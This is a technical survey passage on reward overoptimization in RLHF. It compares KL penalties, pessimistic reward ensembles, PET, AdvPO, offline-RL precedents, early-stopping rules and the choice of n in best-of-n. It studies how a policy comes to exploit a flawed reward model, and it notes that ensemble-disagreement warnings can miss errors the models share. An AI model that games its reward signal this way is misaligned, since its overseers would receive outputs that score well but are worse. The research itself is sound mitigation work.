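The choice of goal matters most for overoptimization, because gold reward doesn't include the KL penalty. Even with a perfect reward model, the best penalized policy can earn less gold reward than another policy, by up to β times the other policy's KL divergence. If the other policy always gives a response that the reference policy gives one time in 1,000, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats. With β = 0.1, the possible shortfall is then 0.69 points on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering β reduces the possible shortfall but makes the guarantee for a KL penalty alone much weaker.

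Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage isn't enough to learn preferences that no reward function can describe, such as circular ones. This seems to contradict a guarantee for such preferences from Wu and colleagues, which they describe as requiring only single-policy coverage. But their guarantee is again for a goal that includes the KL penalty, and it requires coverage of the reference policy and includes a factor of exp(8/β).

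Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses reduces the need for pessimism. Wu and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, simply following the current reward estimate gives a total loss that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, though again with a factor of e^(1/β). In their simulations, with six responses and β = 1, this approach and optimism performed similarly. They didn't test pessimism or fixed data.

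The remaining disagreement is about weak KL penalties on fixed data. Failure is possible in that setting, and a valid lower bound or a chi-squared penalty can prevent it.

### From confidence bounds to five neural reward models

A lower confidence bound has to hold for all responses at once, but taking the lowest of five scores doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each model independently overrates a response half the time. Then all five overrate it with probability 1/32. Among 100 such responses, the chance that all five models overrate at least one is 96%, and optimization will favor those responses. To prevent this, the deduction in Ji and colleagues' algorithm grows with the number of responses, but the ensemble has five models however many responses there are.

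Real ensemble members are also trained on the same labels. In the three-response example, the third response wins its only comparison, so five models that fully fit the same 1,001 comparisons would all overrate it. A confidence bound based on counts would still lower its score, because one comparison is weak evidence no matter how many models are trained on it.

An ensemble does better in the four-response example, where the data contain no information about the rare responses. If each model guesses independently which of them is good, all five make the same wrong guess only 1 time in 32. Otherwise, either they all guess right, or the worst-case rule gives both rare responses a score of 0 and the safe response wins. So an ensemble's value depends on whether its members guess differently when data are missing, and none of the coverage coefficients measures this.

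The theorems also assume that the class of reward functions or policies includes the correct one, and that the labels reflect true quality apart from random noise. A bound that accounts only for random noise can exclude the true reward if there is a shared error. If that error comes from the annotators, collecting more labels from them would narrow the bound without correcting the error.

Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both also assume that the reference policy wrote the responses in the preference data. Where that is false, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant task, a chi-squared penalty toward the reference policy would measure distance from the wrong distribution, just as a KL penalty does. An ensemble could still detect some responses unlike those in the preference data, because its disagreement depends on what the reward models learned, not on the reference policy's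 probabilities.

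## Training on a pessimistic reward without a KL penalty

Researchers have trained good policies on pessimistic scores without keeping them close to a reference policy or a dataset. The clearest successes come from simulated robots, where ensembles of up to 500 small networks replaced the usual constraint. In one language-model experiment, training on a single reward model made pessimistic matched training with a KL penalty, and adding the penalty to the pessimistic reward made the result worse. But the experiment tested only one penalty weight β, so a weaker penalty might have helped.

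### The precedent in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed dataset of actions and their recorded rewards. Because it cannot try new actions, no new evidence corrects an overestimated reward. RLHF with a fixed set of comparisons has the same weakness. The usual remedy is a policy constraint, which keeps the policy's actions close to those in the dataset, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model close to its reference policy.

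Offline methods usually train value networks, which predict the total reward from an action and all later steps. A value network learns partly from its own predictions about the next step, so one overestimate can cause others. A reward model that scores a complete response doesn't have this problem, so offline reinforcement learning is a harder test of pessimistic ensembles in that respect. But the value networks are tiny, so researchers can train hundreds of them.

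In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) proposed a strict constraint on the policy's actions. A generative model suggests ten actions that resemble the data, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest predicted value. They also tested whether an ensemble could constrain the policy instead. They trained 4 or 10 value networks on a million steps from an expert controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot, then trained a policy to choose the actions on which the networks disagreed least. If the networks' disagreement had measured uncertainty perfectly, this policy would have imitated the expert.

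Neither ensemble kept the policy close to the expert's actions, and both did worse than the constrained method. The ensembles did stabilize the value estimates, and the larger one measured uncertainty more accurately. Fujimoto and colleagues thought that a much larger ensemble might work but would require a lot of computation.

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took a standard algorithm that uses the lower of two value estimates and increased the number of networks to as many as 500. Training rewarded the policy for randomness but did not constrain it to stay close to the actions in the data. The table gives average scores on 18 datasets from three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

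| Method | How it stays near the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates the recorded actions | 49.9 |
| BRAC | Penalizes divergence from the recorded actions | 54.0 |
| Fujimoto and colleagues' method | Chooses among actions that resemble the data | 64.2 |
| CQL | Lowers the value of actions outside the data | 73.7 |
| Lowest of 2 networks | No constraint | 16.2 |
| Lowest of 10 to 500 networks | No constraint | 84.5 |
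| Lowest of 10 to 50 diversified networks | No constraint | 85.2 |

Dropping the constraint gave very poor results with only two networks. With enough networks, the unconstrained policies beat all four constrained methods and chose actions further from the data than CQL did. The number required was 10 for one robot, 20 to 100 for another and 200 to 500 for Hopper.

Taking the lowest estimate from a larger ensemble acts like a heavier uncertainty penalty. If the networks' estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of 5 is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 500 is about 3.0 below. Taking the lowest of five reward models, as is common in RLHF, is therefore a fairly mild penalty. A developer could subtract three standard deviations instead, but five models give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, and a larger multiple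 doesn't correct errors that all five share.

The diversified version addresses part of that problem. An and colleagues found that performance fell when the networks agreed about which small change to an action would increase its value. If every network wrongly predicts that a slightly longer stride is better, even the lowest estimate for that stride is too high. Adding a training term that discourages this agreement reduced the number of networks needed for Hopper from 200–500 to 50.

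Ensembles without a constraint also need enough data. On a task with only 25 human demonstrations of a robotic hand turning a pen, the ordinary ensemble of 100 networks scored 9.5, compared with 25.8 for plain imitation and 52.1 for the diversified ensemble.

### Independent networks and the return of the constraint

*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) identifies a flaw in training all the networks in an ensemble toward the same pessimistic estimate of future value, as An and colleagues' method does. The paper proves that, for an idealized kind of very wide network, this shared target can turn the intended deduction into a bonus. In 221 of 1,000 small simulations, at least one action received such a bonus. The paper proposes letting each network learn from its own predictions and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation across the networks only when training the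 policy.

Reward models learn from fixed human labels, so this flaw doesn't affect them. The group's results on ensemble size and shared weights are more relevant. The best earlier method in their comparison scored 39.6 and 47.5 on two large mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to cross. Four independent networks scored 46.8 and 58.2, and 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4. Ensembles whose members shared most of their weights took less compute but failed under most settings on the maze tasks. Ahmed and colleagues' three-headed reward model did about as well as three separate ones, but on an easier test of uncertainty.

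On simpler robot tasks, increasing the independent ensemble from 4 to 64 networks made no noticeable difference. With shared estimates and the lowest-score rule, the larger ensemble did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This is somewhat at odds with An and colleagues' success on similar tasks, and suggests that the benefit of very large ensembles depends on implementation details.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also brought back a constraint, a training term that raises the value of recorded actions and lowers that of the policy's own actions. In the settings they report for nine maze tasks, every ensemble of 4 networks used this term, while ensembles of 64 needed no constraint on two of the tasks. They found that the constraint could be necessary when the data cover only a narrow range of behaviour or when small deviations can have large consequences. Narrow data probably helps explain Fujimoto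 and colleagues' failure, because their dataset contained only expert actions, which give an ensemble little basis for predicting which actions are bad.

Later work has continued to combine the two methods. Zheng (2025), in *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks*, credits Beeson and Montana (2024) with a systematic study of ensembles combined with behaviour cloning, and notes that long training times remained a problem. Zheng's algorithm uses 10 or 20 diversified networks and a behaviour-cloning term. Zheng tested four weights for that term, from 0 to 0.1, and 0.01 generally worked best, although a weight of 0 was better on some datasets. Doubling the number of networks did not always help, because the deduction became too large for some datasets. Removing the ensemble made performance much worse.

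The constraint may help partly by speeding up training. On one Hopper dataset, Zheng's algorithm scored 101.1 after a million training steps, while An and colleagues' diversified ensemble scored 33.7 after the same number. That ensemble had reached 101.0 on a version of the dataset after three million steps. Zheng's algorithm also differs in other ways, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

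As of early 2025, offline reinforcement learning offered good evidence that a strong enough ensemble can replace a constraint on some tasks, but also evidence that a small constraint often remains useful, even when the ensemble has far more networks than anyone uses as reward models.

### How PET makes one reward model pessimistic

Xu and colleagues call their method PET, for pessimistic reward fine-tuning. It starts with an ordinary reward model and repeats four steps:

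1. Draw 64 responses to a prompt from the starting language model and let the current reward model choose its favourite.
2. Draw a reference response from the same language model, at a lower temperature so that the response is more typical.
3. Adjust the reward model to reduce the favourite's lead over the reference response, while continuing to fit the human comparisons.
4. Go on to new prompts, where the adjusted reward model may choose different favourites.

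The reward model r minimizes

E[r(x, y_best)] − E[r(x, y_ref)] + w · L(r),

where y_best is the favourite, y_ref is the reference response and L(r) is the average error in predicting the human labels. The weight w, which is 10 in the experiments, sets the cost of contradicting the labels. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* uses a similar objective but includes a KL penalty and considers policies other than best-of-n.

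Adversarial training usually requires a second learner that keeps adapting to the reward model. PET doesn't need one, because no other way of choosing among the same 64 responses gives a higher average r than picking the response that r scores highest. The gradient calculation can also treat this choice as fixed, because a tiny change in the scores has no first-order effect through it.

A simplified case shows how the comparisons limit the pessimism. Suppose that people compared the favourite directly with the reference response and preferred the favourite with probability p. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a predicted preference of p − 1/w. With p = 80% and w = 10, PET lowers the prediction to 70%, and the favourite's lead falls from 1.39 points to 0.85. If the comparisons contain no information about the favourite, lowering its score doesn't worsen the reward model's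 fit to them, so the score keeps falling until another response becomes the favourite. A real reward model scores all responses with the same weights, so lowering one score also changes others.

The method has a guarantee for best-of-n, which assumes that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that scores lie between −R and R, that the class of reward models includes the true reward, and that training finds the exact minimum. With a suitable w, the resulting policy then trails any best-of-n policy with the same starting model and n by at most a constant times (C² + 1)/√N, where N is the number of comparisons and C measures how poorly they cover that best-of-n policy. The constant includes a factor of (1 + e^R)², which is about 445 for R = 3.

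This theorem has no explicit KL penalty, but best-of-n already limits how far the policy can move from the model that supplies the samples. With n = 64, the limit is 3.17 nats. The guarantee doesn't extend to PPO, which can move the policy much further. Xu and colleagues point out that adding a KL term would loosen their bound. A looser upper bound doesn't by itself mean worse policies.

### The test with and without a penalty

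For the main experiment, Xu's group trained 1-billion-parameter policies and reward models on the task of summarizing Reddit posts. They ran PPO on the ordinary and the pessimistic reward, each with and without a KL penalty. A larger language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The starting policy won 25.6% of these comparisons.

| Reward | With KL penalty (β = 0.05) | Without KL penalty |
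|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% at 9.2 nats | 7.2% at 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic (PET) | 36.0% at 11.6 nats | 40.8% at 114.0 nats |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward ruined the policy, while training on the pessimistic reward gave the best result in the table. This is strong evidence that pessimism can prevent collapse where a KL penalty or early stopping would otherwise be needed. It also shows that a policy can move over 100 nats from its reference and still write good summaries, although some of that distance may come from changes unrelated to quality.

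The evidence that the unpenalized policy is better than an ordinary penalized one is much weaker. The unpenalized policy leads by 0.6 percentage points, but even with 1,000 test posts, each win rate would have a sampling error of about 1.5 points. A second random seed brought the averages to 41.4% and 40.5%, still a small gap.

In direct comparisons between the two, the judge preferred the unpenalized PET policy's summaries 57.2% of the time. If the judge rated summaries on a single scale of quality, the policies' win rates of 40.8% and 40.2% against the same human summaries would predict only about 50.6%. The judge may be responding to a difference in style that matters less when it compares either policy's summaries with human ones. Against DPO, the PET policy won only 50.1% of direct comparisons.

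Best-of-n gives cleaner evidence that PET improves the reward, because the same n sets the same limit on distance.

| Responses per prompt | Ordinary reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| 32 | 32.0% | 36.6% |
| 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |

PET led at every n, so it changed which responses the policy selected. However, the ordinary reward was not yet being overoptimized, and its win rate was still rising at n = 128, where PET's lead was smallest. PET also trains the reward model further on the human comparisons. Xu's group reports no control with this extra training but without the adversarial term, so some of the gain could come from the extra training.

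On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the unpenalized PET policy scored 98.3 out of 100 for positive sentiment, compared with 91.8 for penalized PPO and 95.0 for DPO. PET averaged 96.1 over two seeds, which implies that the second seed scored about 93.9, below DPO. The score comes from the same model that labelled the training comparisons, so it measures the true objective exactly. But it rewards only sentiment, so a policy could drift into unnatural but cheerful prose without scoring lower.

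### Whether the penalty was unnecessary or too strong

The main evidence against combining the methods is the lower row of the PPO table, where adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic reward reduced the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%. But Xu's group lists only one KL weight, 0.05, and reports no sweep. Coste and colleagues' pessimistic ensembles did best with a weight of 0.01 and still needed that small penalty to prevent a late decline. The best weight for PET could be anywhere between 0 and 0.05, and a policy trained with it might beat both results in the row.

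With the same β, the penalized PET policy moved slightly further from the reference than the ordinary one, 11.6 nats against 9.2, and was worse. Score compression alone cannot explain this, because it would have kept the policy closer to the reference. Near the reference policy, the pessimistic reward apparently gave less quality per nat, perhaps because PET had also lowered the scores of some good summaries. Much further out, it reached about the same quality as the ordinary reward had at 9.2 nats. Two points per reward are too few to trace a curve, but the results are roughly consistent with PET delaying the peak in quality without raising it much.

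The result is only indirect evidence about ensembles, because PET can correct some errors that similar reward models would share. PET's success with a 1-billion-parameter policy also may not carry over to larger policies, which might exploit the reward in different ways.

Developers train some reasoning models without a KL penalty. When the reward comes from a rule that checks the final answer, this doesn't test whether pessimism makes a learned reward safe to use without the penalty, because there is no reward model whose errors an ensemble could correct.

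### Less caution from a worst case over whole reward functions

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvPO, a method meant to achieve pessimism with less computation. AdvPO uses one reward model and keeps the KL penalty in its objective. It treats the score as a weighted sum of the features in the model's last layer, and assumes that the features are sound but the weights are uncertain. The comparison data determine some weights more precisely than others, which gives a region of plausible weights.

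Like Yan and colleagues' formal objective, AdvPO uses the worst case for the policy as a whole instead of a separate one for each response. Here that worst case is a single set of weights from the region. If g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of reference responses, the deduction is

b · √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

where M summarizes the features in the comparison data and b sets the size of the region. The deduction is large when the policy has shifted, on average, in a direction that the data hardly cover.

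Suppose the only uncertainty is how much people like or dislike length, up to 0.5 points per 10 words in either direction. Half of a policy's summaries are 20 words longer than the reference summaries and half are 20 words shorter. Taking the worst case separately for each summary deducts 1 point from every one, as if people disliked both longer and shorter summaries. AdvPO deducts nothing, because the average length hasn't changed. If all the summaries were 20 words longer, both approaches would deduct 1 point. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for the same uncertainty region, AdvPO's deduction is never larger than the average of the separate deductions.

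The AdvPO test used a 7-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward model, a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and preference data with 30% of the labels flipped. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), ordinary PPO overoptimized on both datasets, while AdvPO mostly avoided this and stayed at a small KL divergence. PET also succeeded, but its policy moved far from its reference. AdvPO's deduction grows as the policy's average features move away from those of the reference responses, which in this test were the better responses from the dataset, so the deduction itself partly acts as a constraint on the policy.

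The same experiments suggest caution about small ensembles. On Reddit summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did not rise steadily as the proxy reward drifted from the gold reward, and using five models did not fix this. The uncertainty from the last layer of one 7-billion-parameter model tracked the drift better.

Zhang's group ran a second test with reward models trained on human preferences and set β = 0.05 for every method. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The table gives AdvPO's results on 100 Reddit posts.

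| Opponent | AdvPO wins | Ties | AdvPO loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| Separate deduction for each response, same uncertainty estimate | 67% | 3% | 30% |
| Variance penalty with three reward models | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 74% | 9% | 17% |

AdvPO clearly beat the more cautious rules, but the reference responses account for much of its advantage. Without them, AdvPO lost to the full method by almost as much as ordinary PPO did. The separate deductions didn't use reference responses, so AdvPO's wins over them don't isolate the effect of a less cautious worst case. On the group's other dataset, of conversations with an assistant, the reference responses were of mixed quality and AdvPO's leads were smaller. Neither test varied β, so they don't show how much AdvPO gains from the KL term.

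### When two kinds of caution add up

A KL penalty and a pessimistic reward often discourage the same responses, because reward models are also likely to disagree on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Some of those responses are good. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 tries and an ordinary answer, worth 1 point less, the rest of the time. With an accurate reward and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the excellent answer 96% of the time. If an ensemble deducts 0.4 points from the excellent answer for disagreement and there is no KL penalty, the best policy always gives it. With both the deduction and β = 0.1, the share drops to 29%. Halving β to 0.05 raises it to 99%, so in this example the deduction and the original KL penalty each work well alone but are too strong together.

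An and colleagues observed something similar when they added more networks to CQL, which already lowers the value of actions outside the data. The table shows each robot's scores on data collected by a mediocre policy. The last row uses an ensemble without CQL, with 10, 500 and 20 networks for the three robots, in order.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, 2 networks | 46.9 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
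| CQL, 5 networks | 47.1 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| CQL, 10 networks | 45.9 | 60.1 | 70.9 |
| CQL, 100 networks | 43.7 | 43.7 | 71.3 |
| Ensemble alone | 67.5 | 100.3 | 87.9 |

Five networks did no harm, but 100 lowered CQL's score on Hopper by almost a third. The researchers don't mention weakening CQL's own penalty as the ensemble grew, so the comparison shows the effect of adding pessimism to an existing constraint without weakening it. Ghasemipour and colleagues advise weakening the constraint as the deduction for disagreement gets heavier. In their maze experiments, too strong a constraint was worse than none, except with a single network.

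Pessimism also needs tuning when a developer uses it without a KL penalty. Zhang's group tried four sizes for the region of plausible weights. A region that is too small may exclude the true reward, and one that is too large makes the policy too cautious to learn much. The group also rescaled the reward after the deduction, because smaller rewards had acted like a lower learning rate.

Excessive caution could plausibly explain the 36.0% in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which used the same β = 0.05 for the pessimistic reward that suited the ordinary one. Training on the PET reward at β = 0.01 and 0.005 would test this directly. If neither run beat 40.8%, the claim that the penalty is unnecessary would be much stronger.

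## When to stop: training steps and the number of samples

Early stopping depends on a measure of true quality, and every practical measure misses some reward errors. A pessimistic ensemble can reduce the harm from stopping late, but it may also make disagreement between the reward models a less reliable warning to stop. Best-of-n sampling with a pessimistic score still needs a cap on n unless the score keeps flawed responses from ranking first.

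### Four substitutes for the gold reward

| Signal | When to stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget | The policy reaches a set distance from the reference policy | Harmful changes that add little KL |
| Held-out reward model | A reward model that plays no part in training gives lower scores | Errors it shares with the training reward models |
| Human ratings | People begin to prefer an earlier version of the policy | Small declines, and flaws that raters don't notice |
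| Ensemble disagreement | The variance across the reward models rises | Errors that all the models make |

Stopping at a fixed KL budget takes the fewest resources, but KL distance alone isn't enough to tell whether the reward is still reliable. In Eisenstein and colleagues' runs, the share of answers with lists rose from 8% to half, a change that can add as little as 0.6 nats. Xu and colleagues' unpenalized policy still wrote good summaries at 114 nats.

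Another option is to watch how fast the KL divergence grows. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do this to abandon unpromising training settings early. They end a trial if the KL divergence grows by more than a set percentage for several steps in a row, or if the training reward drops sharply or stays at zero. In their ablation, removing these rules lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.4%.

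Neither rule is suited to detecting overoptimization, during which the training reward rises. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps. At that rate, it would increase by 21% from step 10 to step 11 but by only 0.2% from step 1,000 to step 1,001. A limit on percentage growth would therefore stop a run near its start or not at all.

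A held-out reward model can reveal overoptimization too late. Eisenstein and colleagues' T5-XXL judge, which shared its training data with the reward models, showed less overoptimization than PaLM 2 did. A developer with five reward models could train against four and hold out the fifth. This would probably reduce performance only slightly, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of four and five performed similarly, but the fifth model would miss any error that came from the data it shared with the other four.

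Human ratings come closest to the real goal, but they are expensive. A developer needs about 5,000 comparisons per policy to detect a 2-point fall in win rate between two saved policies at two standard errors. Raters can also miss a flaw, as they did in OpenAI's user tests of the overly eager GPT-4o update.

### Stopping on the wrong measure

*Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to use tools over several turns, uses a toy model to compare stopping on the true reward with stopping on a surrogate. The policy has one adjustable number, θ. Training maximizes the surrogate 1 − e^(−θ), which always rises with θ. The true reward is 1 − e^(−θ) − 0.15θ, which peaks at 0.565 when θ is about 1.9.

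The researchers simulated 400 runs with noisy evaluations and stopped each run after four evaluations without improvement.

| Stopping signal | Average stopping step | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9.2 | 0.560 |
| Surrogate | 19.0 | 0.547 |
| None (60 steps) | 60 | 0.449 |

Stopping on the surrogate loses only 0.013 in true reward here, partly by luck. The surrogate never falls, so the rule stops the run only because the surrogate's gains, about 0.004 per step by then, are small compared with the evaluation noise of 0.02. More precise evaluations would delay the stop and lower the true reward.

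The true reward in this toy example also falls slowly, because the example uses a mild linear penalty for illustration. In the earlier example with three responses (ordinary, good and flawed), training for twice the optimal time lowers the gold reward from 0.20 to −0.59.

A held-out measure can also mislead if it covers the wrong tasks. In one of the paper's real training runs, with Nemotron-Super-120B, the score on a tool-use benchmark peaked at step 15. The validation score on tasks like those in training rose from 60.2% to 71.8% and peaked at step 35. A developer who stopped at the validation peak would have chosen a policy that did worse on the benchmark than the one from step 15. The evidence is limited because each benchmark score came from a single evaluation, and the reward came from checks on tool calls, not from a learned reward model.

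### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that prevents any fall in true reward, provided the developer can put an upper bound on the proxy's error. The paper represents a policy as a vector of how often it takes each action in each situation, and a reward as a vector of the values of those actions. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results gives the policy's total reward. The angle θ between the proxy and true reward vectors measures the proxy's error.

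At first, training can move the policy straight in the direction of the proxy reward. Eventually some probabilities reach zero and can't fall further, so the policy has to turn and move at an angle φ to the proxy reward. The true reward's direction may be up to θ from the proxy's on the other side, so the true reward could start to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°.

The developer can calculate φ from the proxy reward, because the gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ. The rule is to stop training when this gain drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 10°, training can continue until the gain has dropped to 17% of the maximum, but if θ is 45°, it has to stop at 71%.

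Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they had built both rewards. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule and in none with it. However, stopping lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment.

Part of this loss was unavoidable. In about 80% of the experiments the true reward would not have fallen, so stopping early could only reduce it or leave it unchanged. The rule has to stop training as soon as any reward within the angle θ could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. The losses were smaller when θ was small.

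If θ is underestimated, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would have without the rule. Overestimating θ only makes the rule stop sooner. The researchers suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward.

The rule would be hard to use for language models, because the angle counts every response equally, even those the policy rarely gives. In the three-response example, the proxy and gold rewards are about 142° apart because they disagree so strongly about the flawed response. At that angle, no step is provably safe, although early training doubles the gold reward. Most possible texts are nonsense, so a language model's angle would probably depend mainly on responses the model never produces.

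The rule is a form of pessimism that needs only one reward model. It picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that training passes through, as long as the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking. The group also derived an objective for finding the policy with the highest worst-case reward, even if ordinary training would not pass through it. Optimizing that objective gives a worst-case reward at least as high as the best stopping point does, and possibly higher. A pessimistic ensemble could have the same advantage over early stopping if its lowest scores were valid lower bounds.

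### Disagreement as a warning sign

Ensemble disagreement is a convenient signal because a developer training against an ensemble already has the scores. Coste and colleagues tracked the variance between their reward models during PPO.

| Labels | Starting variance | Increase under the mean rule | Increase under the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Low | Almost 3-fold | Small |
| 25% flipped | Much higher | About 2.5-fold | About 20% (λ = 0.1) |

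Label noise raised the variance before training began, so no single threshold would suit every ensemble. A developer could instead stop when the variance has doubled. This would have stopped both mean-rule runs, but not the run with noisy labels and a variance penalty.

The variance penalty steers the policy toward responses on which the reward models agree, whether they are all right or all wrong, so the variance becomes harder to interpret. Without a KL penalty, the pessimistic rules still allowed a late decline in gold reward. If the variance stayed nearly flat during this period, it gave no warning of the decline.

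Flat uncertainty can also be a correct sign that nothing is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that the uncertainty of the policy's responses rose significantly under ordinary PPO but remained stable under AdvPO, which mostly avoided overoptimization.

Researchers could test whether penalizing disagreement weakens it as a warning by training a policy against a variance-penalized ensemble, without a KL penalty, until the gold reward falls. At each checkpoint, they would also measure the variance of a second ensemble not used in training, preferably one whose members come from other pretraining runs.

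| Gold reward | Variance in training ensemble | Variance in second ensemble | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises first | Rises first | Disagreement still works as a warning |
| Falls | Stays flat | Rises first | The penalty has weakened the warning, and a second ensemble restores it |
| Falls | Stays flat | Stays flat | The models share the error, so disagreement can't reveal it |
| Does not fall | Stays flat | Stays flat | The lack of a warning was correct |

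Coste and colleagues measured variance only within the ensemble that supplied the reward, so their measurements can't be used to tell the second case from the third. The second ensemble would add little compute to each training step, because it only has to score samples from the saved versions. The main added compute would be for training its reward models.

### Choosing n

In best-of-n, n sets both the bound on KL divergence and the stopping point. A larger sample is more likely to include an excellent response, but also more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrates.

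Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose n from a sample of responses that have both proxy and gold scores. They convert the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1, and look for the n at which

∫ g(u) · (1 + n · ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0,

where g(u) is the gold reward of responses at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The factor 1 + n · ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it. Raising n slightly makes responses above this line more likely and responses below it less likely. The line is at about the 90th percentile for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. At the best n, the gold reward gained above the line exactly offsets the gold reward lost below it.

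This method needs gold scores only once, for calibration. They could come from a language model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every response. But the chosen n is only as reliable as those scores, and a single n can be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point. The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for responses in the top 0.1% of proxy scores and for those between the 37th and 90th percentiles, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward is then 0.53 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so the curve has two turning points.

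The conclusion holds if the gold reward itself rises to a single peak and then falls as the proxy score increases. Overoptimization plausibly follows this pattern, but a developer who relies on it should test values of n well beyond the first decline.

The group tested their methods on Coste and colleagues' responses, with newly trained 44-million-parameter reward models. Where best-of-n overoptimized, choosing n this way recovered the peak gold reward. They also tried soft best-of-n, which samples one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β) instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. With a well-chosen β, it reached the peak gold reward without the later fall, even when n was large.

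As n grows, soft best-of-n approaches the best policy under a KL penalty of β, so this is another case in which a penalty can replace early stopping. When the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, sampling from the reference policy without selection was best.

### Whether a pessimistic score still needs a cap

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound that shows why best-of-n needs a cap. Let ε be the reward model's typical error on responses from the reference policy, and let C be the coverage coefficient of a good comparison policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-n trails the comparison policy by at most

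C/n + ε · √n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 at n = 100, 0.33 at n = 1,000 and about 1 at n = 10,000. The group also constructed problems in which best-of-n does lose about ε · √n, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proof.

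A more accurate score raises the best n, but n still needs a cap. In this bound, halving ε raises the best n by 59% and reduces the loss at that n by 37%. This helps explain how Coste and colleagues' pessimistic ensembles could show no fall in performance up to n = 12,500 and still peak at a larger n.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called inference-time pessimism, which removes the need for a cap by adding a chi-squared penalty when choosing among the samples. It uses one reward model, not an ensemble, and a coefficient γ that sets the strength of the penalty:

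1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, (r − τ)/γ) over the N responses equals 1. This quantity is each response's weight.
3. Go through the responses in order, accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

A response's weight grows only in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold, so a rare response with a very high score can't dominate as easily as it can under best-of-n. For a fixed γ, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. Once N is that large, extra samples can still reduce quality, but not below the guaranteed level.

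The three-response example shows what a pessimistic score adds to each method. The flawed response has a gold reward of −2 and makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output. The columns show the average gold reward for three possible scores of the flawed response. The good response always scores 1. The last two rows assume a very large N.

| Method | Flawed response scores 3 | Scores 1.1 | Scores 0 |
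|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-35 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Best-of-1,000 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 1.00 |
| Inference-time pessimism, γ = 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Inference-time pessimism, γ = 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so lowering the flawed response's score from 3 to 1.1 doesn't change which response it selects. The peak stays at about n = 35, and a developer who doesn't cap n would still end up with the flawed response. The correction removes the need to stop only if it moves the flawed response below the good one. Real responses have many different scores, so a partial correction would usually change some rankings, but the highest-scoring response could still be a bad one.

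Inference-time pessimism also benefits from partial corrections to the score. With γ = 0.01, lowering the flawed response's score from 3 to 1.1 raises the gold reward from 0.38 to 0.94. In this example, a pessimistic score and a chi-squared penalty work well together because the lower score makes a weak penalty safe.

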